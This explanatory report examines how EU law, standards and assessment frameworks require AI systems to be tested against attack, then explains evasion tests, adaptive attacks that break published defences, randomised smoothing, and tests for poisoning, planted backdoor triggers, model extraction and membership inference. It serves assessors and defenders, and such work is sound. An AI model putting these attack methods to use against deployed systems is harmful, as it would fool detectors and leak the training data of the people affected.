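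Article 55 has different rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Large language models are the main example. Its rules about attacks apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection. The accompanying recital lists threats such as accidental leaks, theft of the model and circumvention of its safety measures.

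Article 55's testing duty is much clearer than Article 15, where a provider has to infer from words like "appropriate" that it should attack its own system. Article 55 lists testing and cybersecurity as separate duties, although Nolte and colleagues describe the testing as a way to ensure cybersecurity. If testing were only a means to security, a company with excellent protection around its model might claim that it needed little testing. Because the duties are separate, meeting one does not satisfy the other, so a company that guards its model's files perfectly must still test whether an ordinary user can persuade the model to help with a crime.

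Nolte and colleagues also consider whether Article 55's "adequate" requires less than Article 15's "appropriate". It might in English, but the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions each use a single word in both places, which is good evidence that the legislators meant the same thing. A more important difference is that Article 55 does not explicitly require robustness against accidents. A language model that fails on unfamiliar but innocent inputs would raise no issue under Article 55, though Article 15 would apply to any high-risk system built with that model.

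A 2025 Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. Providers may rely on a code that the EU authorities have assessed as adequate, but the European Parliament and Council stress that following one does not create a presumption of conformity. The EU relies on standards to create that presumption.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

Standards are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into instructions an engineer can follow. They are voluntary, but once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

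The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, missed that deadline. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), went out for comment in May 2026, and the catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. The draft carries a warning that it may change and should not be referred to as a European Standard.

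It contains both measures and tests. The provider first identifies the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. This is close to a threat model, which ALTAI does not call for. It then gives measures against each of the five items in Article 15(5), with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling them. "Control" here means limiting the damage, which is narrower than its usual meaning in security. Another heading covers generative AI.

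The part on testing includes resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, attempts to extract confidential information, and red-teaming. It also has headings for what the attacker knows, which events in a system's life call for testing, and acceptance criteria. ALTAI's question about red-teaming omits these details. But measures take up about twelve pages, and tests only about three. The acceptance criteria share a page with red-teaming and the start of the rules on documentation, so there is hardly room to set pass thresholds for different kinds of system.

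Some definitions settle questions that the Act leaves open. The drafters define both direct and indirect prompt injection. They define a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, so engineers at least know where to look. They limit "adversarial example" to inputs with a small alteration, which excludes a wig, but their broader definition of model evasion includes it.

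CEN-CENELEC leaves ordinary IT security out of the standard, on the grounds that other standards cover it. A provider could therefore follow every clause and still have badly protected servers. Organisational controls appear mainly as recommendations in an annex. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use something else and justify the choice in its documentation. Some of this freedom is necessary because attacks and defences change quickly, but it also means that two providers could follow the same standard and do very different amounts of work.

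### The Spanish guideline

AESIA's guideline is available now and is more concrete. It is meant to help companies until the European standards are ready. The agency developed it with companies and experts in a Spanish pilot of the Act's rules, and revised it on 10 December 2025. AESIA planned another revision after the Omnibus.

The guideline recommends both controls and tests. The provider lists everything that needs protection, such as the training data, model and software, and everyone who works with these assets. It then develops a threat model and matches each vulnerability with a defence. For example, the provider can defend against extraction by rounding the model's answers or adding statistical noise, so that an attacker learns less from each query. It can also limit the number of queries from each user or device to make it harder to infer facts about the training data.

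AESIA calls access control the "first and real line of defence" for many of the measures. It recommends giving each person only the access their work requires, and checking identity by more than a password. But in one of AESIA's worked examples, an imaginary system that decides on applications for public aid, access control can't keep out the people with the most to gain from fooling the system, because they are the applicants, who enter the data themselves. The imaginary provider therefore screens inputs for suspicious values and trains the model on adversarial examples.

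It also has a red team that reruns automated attacks whenever the developers change the model. This is good advice, because a test of one version is weak evidence about how a changed version will behave. Elsewhere, AESIA recommends penetration tests "oriented to Artificial Intelligence", in which the testers try evasion, inversion and extraction attacks. A test of only passwords and servers would not meet this recommendation.

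AESIA's guidance on backdoors is weaker. It recommends scanning the code and running the same kinds of penetration test. But a backdoor learned in training is in the model's parameters, where a code scanner will not find it, and testers who try evasion, inversion and extraction would find the trigger only by luck. The guideline covers much of what a provider should do, but it sets no attack success rate at which a system passes, so a provider cannot use it to determine when it has done enough.

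### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council cited the delay in producing standards as one reason for the postponement. They left the wording of Article 15 unchanged, but added the route through the Cyber Resilience Act and changed who must comply with the article and when.

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as education, employment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
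| Products in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Not directly; the Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Systems for public authorities, including those already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

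By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it can limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 15, for Annex I products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well as the Act does. The effect on protection against attacks will depend on whether the Commission insists that those laws cover attacks on models as well as on devices.

The new dates apply to high-risk systems, not Article 55, and none of the recitals mentions a change to that article. The legislators removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes of practice through an implementing act, reasoning that the codes have too little legal effect to need it.

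Under the exemption for older systems, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a credit-scoring system on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design to private customers without meeting Article 15. Attacks will improve in the meantime, but the design has to stay essentially the same to keep the exemption. A provider that leaves a weakness in place stays exempt, but rebuilding the model to make it more secure may count as a "significant" change, which would require the provider to comply with all of Article 15.

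## How do assessment frameworks outside the AI Act state the requirement?

A company can use one of several other frameworks until Article 15 applies, or if the AI Act doesn't cover its system. Some require the company to attack its own model, while others focus far more on protecting the model.

### Who issues the frameworks and who checks compliance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary, and nobody checks whether an organisation follows it. "Secure and resilient" is one of the qualities NIST expects of trustworthy AI. The item covering it, Measure 2.7, is a single sentence. According to myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, a web page that reproduces the text, the system's security and resilience "are evaluated and documented". In an earlier step called Map, the organisation itself identifies what to evaluate.

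AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* began in 2022 as a pilot by two Singapore government agencies. The current version, from May 2025, also covers generative AI. It has 14 checks on security and 10 on robustness. The organisation answers each with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. Developers can complete the checks themselves, and external auditors can use them on clients. External checks may become more common, since Singapore plans to certify private AI testing companies, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

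The most detailed requirements for testing a model come from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a translation of a catalogue that the institute published in German in 2021. It is meant for developers and the auditors who examine their work.

The European standards body ETSI adopted the standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. It replaced a technical specification from April of that year and is separate from prEN 18282, the draft written for the AI Act. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Another document, TS 104 216, covers how to check compliance.

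HITRUST, a certification body for information security, certifies AI systems, but only as an addition to one of its general security assessments. The certificate is valid for one or two years. A company can get it only for a working AI system that it provides, not for software that nobody has installed or for someone else's chatbot that it uses.

Two international standards apply to the organisation as a whole. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, including policies, responsibilities and regular reviews. ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for managing AI. Certification bodies audit organisations against both. A certificate under either shows that the organisation has a process for dealing with risks, but not how often a particular model fails under attack, so the comparison below leaves both standards out. However, AI Verify Foundation and HITRUST have mapped their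 own requirements to ISO/IEC 42001.

### Four questions for each framework

| Framework | Does it name attacks specific to AI? | Does it demand a test of the model? | Does it demand access controls? | What evidence must the organisation show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Measure 2.7 | Only in the explanatory text, which mentions adversarial examples and data poisoning | An evaluation of the system, of any kind | Not in the item itself | A record of the evaluation |
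| ETSI | Yes, including data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference | Yes, before release and before deployment, but of any kind | Yes, including controls on outside customers' access | An audit trail for models, data and prompts, and logs of use |
| *AI Verify Testing Framework* | Yes, but mostly in general terms such as "adversarial attacks" | Yes, with noise or altered prompts | Yes, including firewalls | Measured results for one robustness check, documents for the rest |
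| Poretschkin and colleagues | Yes, adversarial examples | Yes, of the model alone and of the whole application | Not under robustness; security is a separate part | Targets, reasons for them, test results and any shortfall |
| HITRUST | Yes, including evasion, poisoning, extraction, inversion and prompt injection | Yes, "such as AI red teaming" | Yes, in several separate requirements | Proof to an assessor that the controls are in place and working |

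### A test with noise is not an attack

Three of the five frameworks largely leave open what kind of test is required. ETSI requires developers to ensure that models and systems "have been tested as part of a security assessment process". The organisation that deploys the system must also test it before deployment. ETSI only recommends independent testers and does not specify which attacks they should try. A company could argue that it had tested both the system and the model after checking whether outsiders can get into its servers and sending the model a few harmless inputs.

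*AI Verify Testing Framework* specifies a test for traditional AI in which the organisation adds noise to a dataset and compares the model's accuracy before and after. Another company could repeat this test, but the noise is random, so the results don't show how the model would perform under a deliberate attack.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose that one in a million of the possible small changes to an image makes a model err, and that testers add random noise to 1,000 images. If *p* is the chance that a random change causes an error and *n* is the number of images, the chance that the testers see no errors at all is:

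(1 − *p*)ⁿ = (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

The testers will almost certainly report that the noise had no effect. A white-box attacker, who knows the model's internals, doesn't have to guess which changes to the input will cause an error. A good result with noise is therefore useful evidence that the system can handle a dirty camera lens, but very weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

For generative AI, the organisation alters the prompts in a benchmark and tests the model again. The suggested alterations are synonyms, typing errors, changed punctuation "or adversarial perturbation". Only the last resembles an attack, and the organisation can choose one of the others instead.

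The framework does mention actual attacks elsewhere, under safety. One check includes red-teaming, but the evidence for it is a risk assessment covering matters such as the model's intended uses and a plan to halt its deployment. Red-teaming results appear only in a transparency check, which includes publishing them "where applicable". Another check includes adversarial testing of experimental systems, but the evidence for it is documentation of the organisation's testing "considerations" and policy, which an organisation could produce without having attacked any system.

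### Targets before tests

Like the group behind ALTAI, Poretschkin and colleagues don't set a pass mark, but they make the organisation set one and defend it.

The organisation lists the disturbances its system is likely to meet, such as sensor noise, bad weather and adversarial examples. The framework describes adversarial examples as especially relevant for systems open to the public, including surveillance cameras in public places. The organisation then estimates how often each disturbance will occur, how strong it will be and what damage could follow.

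Next, it decides how much disturbance the model should handle. For a pedestrian detection system, this could be the share of a person's body that is hidden from view. Beyond that limit, the system should detect that it can't process the input reliably and respond in some other way.

For every disturbance within the limit, the organisation chooses a measure of robustness and a target interval (the range of results it will accept), and has to justify both. It then tests the model, first on its own and then as part of the complete application, and records the results.

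In the bank example, specialists got forged identity documents accepted in 4 per cent of their attempts. Under this method, the bank might have decided in advance to accept a success rate between 0 and 1 per cent for forgeries with small alterations. Its result would then be a failure, which it would have to document. It could have chosen 0 to 5 per cent instead, but it would have had to explain in writing why one success in twenty attempts was acceptable, and an auditor could challenge that explanation.

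The framework also requires the organisation to discuss whether its test data differs enough from its training data. An image classifier trained on pictures rotated by 90 degrees may do well when tested on more of the same and still fail on pictures rotated by 45 degrees. Similarly, a model trained to resist one method of attack may do well against that method and badly against another.

Testing the complete application matters because the best protection may be outside the model. In one of the catalogue's examples, someone fools a face recognition system by holding up a photograph. The developers could have the software check for signs of life such as blinking, or add an infrared camera. A test of the model alone would not measure the protection the camera adds.

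The catalogue requires an organisation that misses its targets to document the shortfall, but doesn't disqualify the organisation for it. Whoever relies on the assessment must decide whether to accept the shortfall.

### How binding the wording is

In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI states that developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems are designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". This is stronger than Article 15, which requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Nobody can meet the ETSI requirement literally, because no known defence makes a machine-learning model withstand every attack. ETSI also warns that a "higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls. A sensible assessor would probably read the requirement as a duty to make a serious effort.

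ETSI requires a threat analysis but only recommends that it address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. A company that considered only stolen passwords would go against a recommendation, which is easier to excuse than breaking a requirement.

*AI Verify Testing Framework* has a more obvious loophole. One robustness check is to use methods that protect the model against known attacks during training, "including decisions whether to adopt / not adopt the methods". An organisation could therefore answer "yes" if it considered such methods, rejected them all and wrote down its decision. There can be good reasons to reject them, and the framework notes that they may not be possible for every model. But a reader who sees only the "yes" will probably assume that the model has some protection.

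HITRUST reduces this problem by having outside assessors check a company's answers. They look for proof that controls are working, and a company that can't provide it risks not getting the certificate. HITRUST also reports that organisations with its current certificates went two years without a breach. This self-reported result concerns its general security certificates and is weak evidence of whether an AI model can be fooled.

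HITRUST's rules also allow a company to "inherit" controls from a supplier. For example, a company that builds a product on OpenAI's GPT-4o would probably rely on OpenAI to protect the training data, which is reasonable because the company has no access to that data. Relying on OpenAI's tests would be less reasonable, because a model can behave differently once a company adds its own instructions and documents. ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

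### Security standards and machine-learning research

Frameworks that grew out of information security tend to concentrate on controls, while those that grew out of machine-learning research tend to concentrate on tests.

HITRUST has up to 44 requirements, depending on the system. Seven concern access, including limits on who may use the model and how many queries they may send. Only one is about evaluations such as red-teaming, and HITRUST summarises its purpose as "Are the countermeasures working?" The heading "Model robustness" covers reducing or anonymising data, making outputs less precise, and further measures for training data, none of which is a test of robustness.

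Poretschkin and colleagues treat adversarial examples as part of reliability, alongside blurred pictures and faulty sensors, because these inputs reveal weaknesses in a model whether or not anyone exploits them. The research they cite there covers training models to be robust and measuring the result. The requirements they borrow from a German catalogue of security criteria for cloud services are for written guidelines, instructions and a process to make people aware of risks.

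*AI Verify Testing Framework* makes the same division. Its first robustness check calls for measured values, while all 14 security checks call for documents, which can include reports on security tests. For the 2023 version, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists tests for fairness, explainability and robustness in the accompanying software, but none for security.

ETSI's standard fits the pattern only in part. It builds on guidelines from cybersecurity agencies and a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, whereas NIST's taxonomy of attacks states that work on adversarial attacks is not a subset of security. Yet ETSI makes testing compulsory. The standard's cybersecurity origins show in its most precise requirements. Developers must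 publish cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let others check that a model's files are genuine, and must keep the environments where they build and adjust models separate. The standard gives no equally exact instructions for attacking a model.

The pattern probably exists because assessors can verify different things in the two fields. In ordinary computer security, many weaknesses have a known remedy, and an assessor can check a system's settings to see whether it is in place. The same remedy works for thousands of organisations, so a list of controls is a practical way to write a standard. Assessors can learn much less by inspecting a machine-learning model. They can't tell from its parameters which inputs will fool it, and no remedy reliably stops evasion, so researchers measure how often the model fails.

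Each approach carries assumptions from its own field. HITRUST's access limits do little about a hostile customer, who already has legitimate access. The machine-learning approach is weaker where it treats an attack like any other disturbance. Poretschkin and colleagues have the organisation estimate how often each disturbance will occur. This works well for rain, which doesn't become more frequent when a model handles it badly. Attackers, however, repeat whatever works, so an attack that is rare at the time of the estimate may become common once someone finds that it succeeds.

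## How are predictive models tested against attack, and what do the results show?

A predictive model outputs a label or a score, such as "tumour" or the probability that a borrower will default. To measure how well it withstands evasion, testers look for the most damaging change an attacker could make to each input and count how often the model still answers correctly.

### The steps of a test

Testers first choose a threat model. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker who also knows about any defences around the model.

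Researchers then limit how much the attacker may change the input. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a changed answer would be correct. A common limit for small colour images, called an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. People barely notice such a change. An ℓ2 limit instead applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

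Within the limit, the testers search for the worst input. If *f* is the model, *x* the original image, *y* its correct label and *ε* the limit, they look for the change *δ* that achieves the following:

maximise loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with no value in *δ* larger than *ε* in either direction

Projected gradient descent repeatedly changes an input to increase the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In each repetition, a program calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. It then shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss and moves any value that has crossed the limit back to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000 repetitions.

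Testers report a model's accuracy both on unaltered inputs and under attack. In 2020, RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under attack, included an ordinary classifier for comparison. It correctly classified 94.78 per cent of unaltered images and 0.00 per cent of altered ones. The AI Act obliges providers to state only accuracy on unaltered inputs, so a customer might never learn how the model performs under attack.

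### How small changes add up

A linear model shows why such tiny changes can do so much damage. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may shift every value by up to *e*. The best strategy is to raise each value that has a positive weight and lower each value that has a negative one. Every shift then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total effect is:

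largest change in score = *e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

A black and white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. Suppose every weight in a linear model has a size of 0.02, and *e* is 0.03, so that no pixel can change by more than 3 per cent of its range. An attack can then change the model's score by up to 0.03 × 784 × 0.02, or about 0.47, which is enough to make the model accept an image it had rejected by a margin of 0.4.

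Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the typical change in the score is only 0.03 × 0.02 × √784, or about 0.017. The deliberate attack changes the score 28 times as much. With weights of the same size, this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so testing with random noise is even less informative for larger images.

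For a linear model, a formula gives the exact worst case. In a neural network, the effect of changing one input value depends on the others, so testers have to search for the worst input and may miss it. The accuracy they measure under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy, and a better search could lower that limit.

### Why a weak attack gives false comfort

A high score can mean that the model is robust or that the search for adversarial examples was poor. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented as secure against white-box attackers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven of them relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but did not remove them.

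The researchers adapted their attack to each defence. Some developers cleaned up images before classifying them, using a step that has no gradient. Since a cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, the attacker can ignore the step when calculating the gradient but still run every trial image through it. Other developers altered each image at random so that the gradient kept changing, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions.

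These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent for four of the defences, and to 5, 9 and 55 per cent for the other three.

The two remaining defences used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. One was still 47 per cent accurate under attack. The other was 15 per cent accurate, even though the limit on changes to its inputs was half as large.

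By 2020, researchers knew that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences whose designers had tried to do this, and broke them all. No single strategy worked against every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. These results are a good reason to have someone other than the designer test a defence.

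*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. It counts adversarial training among the defences that survive, but notes that it works poorly for large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

An assessor who can't design an attack can still look for signs that a test was too weak. Athalye and colleagues list five:

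- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Some attacks fail even when the attacker may change the input without limit.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attacks more successful.

Each of these suggests that the search got stuck. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so knowing more about the model should never make the attack worse. Passing all five checks doesn't prove the search was good, but failing one is a strong reason to reject the result. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of this work and checks for large gaps between white-box and black-box results. If Tramèr and colleagues are right, such a tool can expose a bad test but can't replace an attack designed for a particular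 defence.

### The best results so far

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods, so that results are comparable. It describes attacks designed for a particular defence as valuable, but too slow and impossible to standardise. It therefore restricts which models can take part, and argues that a standard attack is accurate enough for those models.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results for all 186 models on the site. The table shows the most robust model in each test and the highest accuracy any ordinary model has achieved on the same unaltered images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000 categories.

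| Images and limit on changes | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The best robust accuracy in the most popular test, which uses CIFAR-10 and limits changes to 8/255, is 75.28 per cent, up from RobustBench's best figure of 65.87 per cent in 2020. This is real progress, but the best model still gets about one in four pictures wrong after changes that people would hardly see, even though it only has to tell apart ten categories, such as cats and lorries. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking may miss later improvements.

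The figures also help assessors judge suppliers' claims. If a supplier says that its image classifier is 98 per cent accurate on a task at least as hard and under a comparable attack, the supplier is more likely to have used a weak test than to have made a breakthrough.

Results depend heavily on the limit on how much an attack may change the input. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small classifier with one form of adversarial training was right 46.95 per cent of the time at a limit of 8/255, 22.29 per cent at 16/255 and 11.48 per cent at 32/255. With another form of training, accuracy fell from 28.04 per cent at 12/255 to zero at 16/255, so a supplier that reported only the 12/255 figure would conceal a complete failure at 16/255.

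A model's measured robustness also depends on how testers measure changes to its input. Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited protection against attacks with an ℓ2 limit. A useful report therefore gives results for several sizes and kinds of change.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models tend to make more mistakes than ordinary models when nobody is attacking them. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model. Part of this gap comes from differences in the two models' designs. Bunzel also compared robust and ordinary models of identical design where published figures allowed it, and found average accuracy losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points, depending on the images and the limit.

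Robust models now lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they used to. On ImageNet, those published in 2019 averaged 62.56 per cent accuracy on such images, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.35 per cent. Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent, while others argue that better training or a different definition of robustness could remove it. It has remained in nearly every comparison so far, so an organisation that buys a robust model today should expect some loss of accuracy.

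Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose a share *q* of a system's inputs are attacks, and that an ordinary model is right 99.5 per cent of the time without an attack but never under attack. With the figures for the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit, the two models make equally many mistakes when:

5.9 × (1 − *q*) = 75.28 × *q*

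This gives a *q* of about 7 per cent. If attacks are rarer than that, the robust model makes more mistakes overall. But if a successful attack does twenty times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the robust model is the better choice once about 0.4 per cent of inputs are attacks. Attacks on a photo app that sorts holiday pictures are unlikely to reach either threshold, but attacks on a bank's identity check might well reach the lower one.

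### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

A single successful attack is enough to break a defence, so its designer has to show that none can succeed. Certified methods prove this for changes to the input up to a stated size. Vassilev and colleagues describe two such methods, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification checks a model's output mathematically but takes a great deal of computing power.

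Randomised smoothing replaces a single classification with a vote. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. If *pA* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and *pB* the probability for the runner-up, no change with an ℓ2 size below *R* can alter the result of the vote:

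*R* = (*s*/2) × (*z*(*pA*) − *z*(*pB*))

Here *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. With *s* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the formula gives:

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud around the image. An attacker who moves the image by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the votes can change. In the worst case, *z*(*pA*) falls by *d*/*s* and *z*(*pB*) rises by *d*/*s*. The runner-up ties with the top class when *z*(*pA*) − *d*/*s* equals *z*(*pB*) + *d*/*s*, and solving for *d* gives *R*.

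The developer can increase *s* to get a larger *R* from the same votes. But more noise makes images harder to recognise, which lowers both *pA* and accuracy.

If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of *R* = 0.64 evenly across the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by only about 3/255. RobustBench's standard test allows every value to shift by up to 8/255, an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74, so a guarantee up to 0.64 would not cover all the attacks in that test.

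The guarantee shows that the answer will stay the same, but that answer may be wrong to begin with. It applies to one input at a time and only to the vote among noisy copies, so an operator who skips the copies to save computing power loses it. Because the program estimates *pA* and *pB* from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being false. It doesn't cover a cropped picture or a wig if the change exceeds *R*, nor does it cover poisoned training data, extraction of the model or leaks of personal data.

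The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports successful attacks even on certified models, including one called the Shadow Attack. This attack makes changes larger than *R*, the limit of the mathematical guarantee, but people still hardly notice them. Smooth shifts in colour are one example.

### Tests for poisoning, backdoors and leaks

Testing for poisoning requires training a new model, whereas evasion tests use the existing one. Developers add a fixed share of tampered examples to a copy of the training data, train a second model on it and compare that model with the original. Overall accuracy may hardly change, so they also need to check the specific inputs an attacker would care about. The result depends on how much of the data they assume the attacker controls, and a report that omits this share is of little use. Repeatedly training very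 large models may be too expensive, in which case developers have to test smaller versions.

To test their protection against backdoors, developers can plant a trigger themselves and see whether their checks find it. A company that has downloaded a finished model needs a different test, because it doesn't know whether the model contains a trigger. It can have a program calculate, for each label, the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any input. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor for that label. This method can miss triggers that are large or that change from image to image.

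Testers measure leakage by carrying out the attacks. For extraction, they train a copy on the model's answers and report how often the copy agrees with the original after a given number of queries. For membership inference, they mix records from the training data with similar records that were not used in training, and count how often the attack correctly separates the two.

Average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose testers use 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 others. The attack labels 51 records as training data, 50 of them correctly, and the rest as not in the training data. It is right in 1,049 of 2,000 cases, or about 52 per cent, which looks barely better than a coin toss. Yet an attacker could be almost certain that those 50 people's records were in the training data. If the records come from a hospital's patients with a rare disease, the hospital needs to know both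 the average accuracy and how many patients an attacker can identify with few false alarms.

### Do real attackers use these methods?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers usually have easier ways to succeed than the attacks used in these tests. Its evidence includes the crudely altered phishing pages that got past a commercial detector. If the paper is right, much of this testing is wasted effort.

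Apruzzese and colleagues explain this with economics. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and defenders prioritise the most likely threats. The head of AI at the security company Sophos told other experts that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common trait, not optimising an adversarial example.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack in queries, but this leaves out the time people spend on it, which may matter more to a criminal.

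Real systems are also harder to attack than the models in most experiments. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past several layers of detection. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as those that need many trial queries, and the spammer gets no immediate feedback to learn from. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that common mistakes in experiments have led research papers to overstate how well black-box attacks work against real cloud services.

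*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Outsiders can't see such a model or freely query it, and the properties of network traffic depend on each other, so an attacker can't freely change one on its own. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little in this field to justify their drawbacks. That is reasonable as long as the model stays secret, but an employee who copied it would have the knowledge that outsiders lack.

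The evidence that attackers never use gradients is weak. In a paper presented in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had found no gradient-based attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Yet their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". A successful evasion may go unnoticed, and even an investigator who finds the altered input may be unable to tell how the attacker made it.

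Supporters of worst-case tests reply that if no change within the limit can fool the model, an attacker can't find one by any method, including guessing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, without using gradients. If testers run both this attack and a gradient attack on the same model and only the gradient attack succeeds, the system's safety depends on attackers not getting hold of the model or a good substitute.

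The reply holds only if the search comes close to the true worst case and the simpler attacker stays within the same limit. Phishing attackers exceed that limit, since cropping a logo or covering part of it changes many pixels by far more than 8/255. Wearing a wig does too. A perfect score on RobustBench would therefore not rule out the simple attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues found. A poor score doesn't show that simple attacks will work either, because an attacker who guesses may never find the inputs that a gradient search finds in seconds.

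Testers can solve much of this problem by keeping the worst-case search but choosing a more realistic limit. For a phishing detector, they could allow cropping of up to 20 per cent, any blur that leaves the text readable, and a patch over part of the logo, then search for the most damaging combination.

Less of this work exists for other kinds of data. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from major security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 63 per cent focused on images. A bank that scores loan applications can't apply one limit to every input, as image tests do with pixels, because applicants can exaggerate their income but can't edit the repayment history in the bank's records. If its model is linear, the bank can give each input its own limit *eᵢ*, set to zero for values the applicant can't change. The worst-case change in the score is then exactly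 the sum of *eᵢ* × |*wᵢ*|, where *wᵢ* is the input's weight.

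## How are language models and AI agents tested against attack, and what do the results show?

Testers of image classifiers can limit each change to 8/255 because a change that small leaves the correct label the same. Text has no equivalent limit because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the right response has changed. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker also has no original input to stay close to, so any text that a language model accepts may be an attack, including a polite question or an ordinary office memo.

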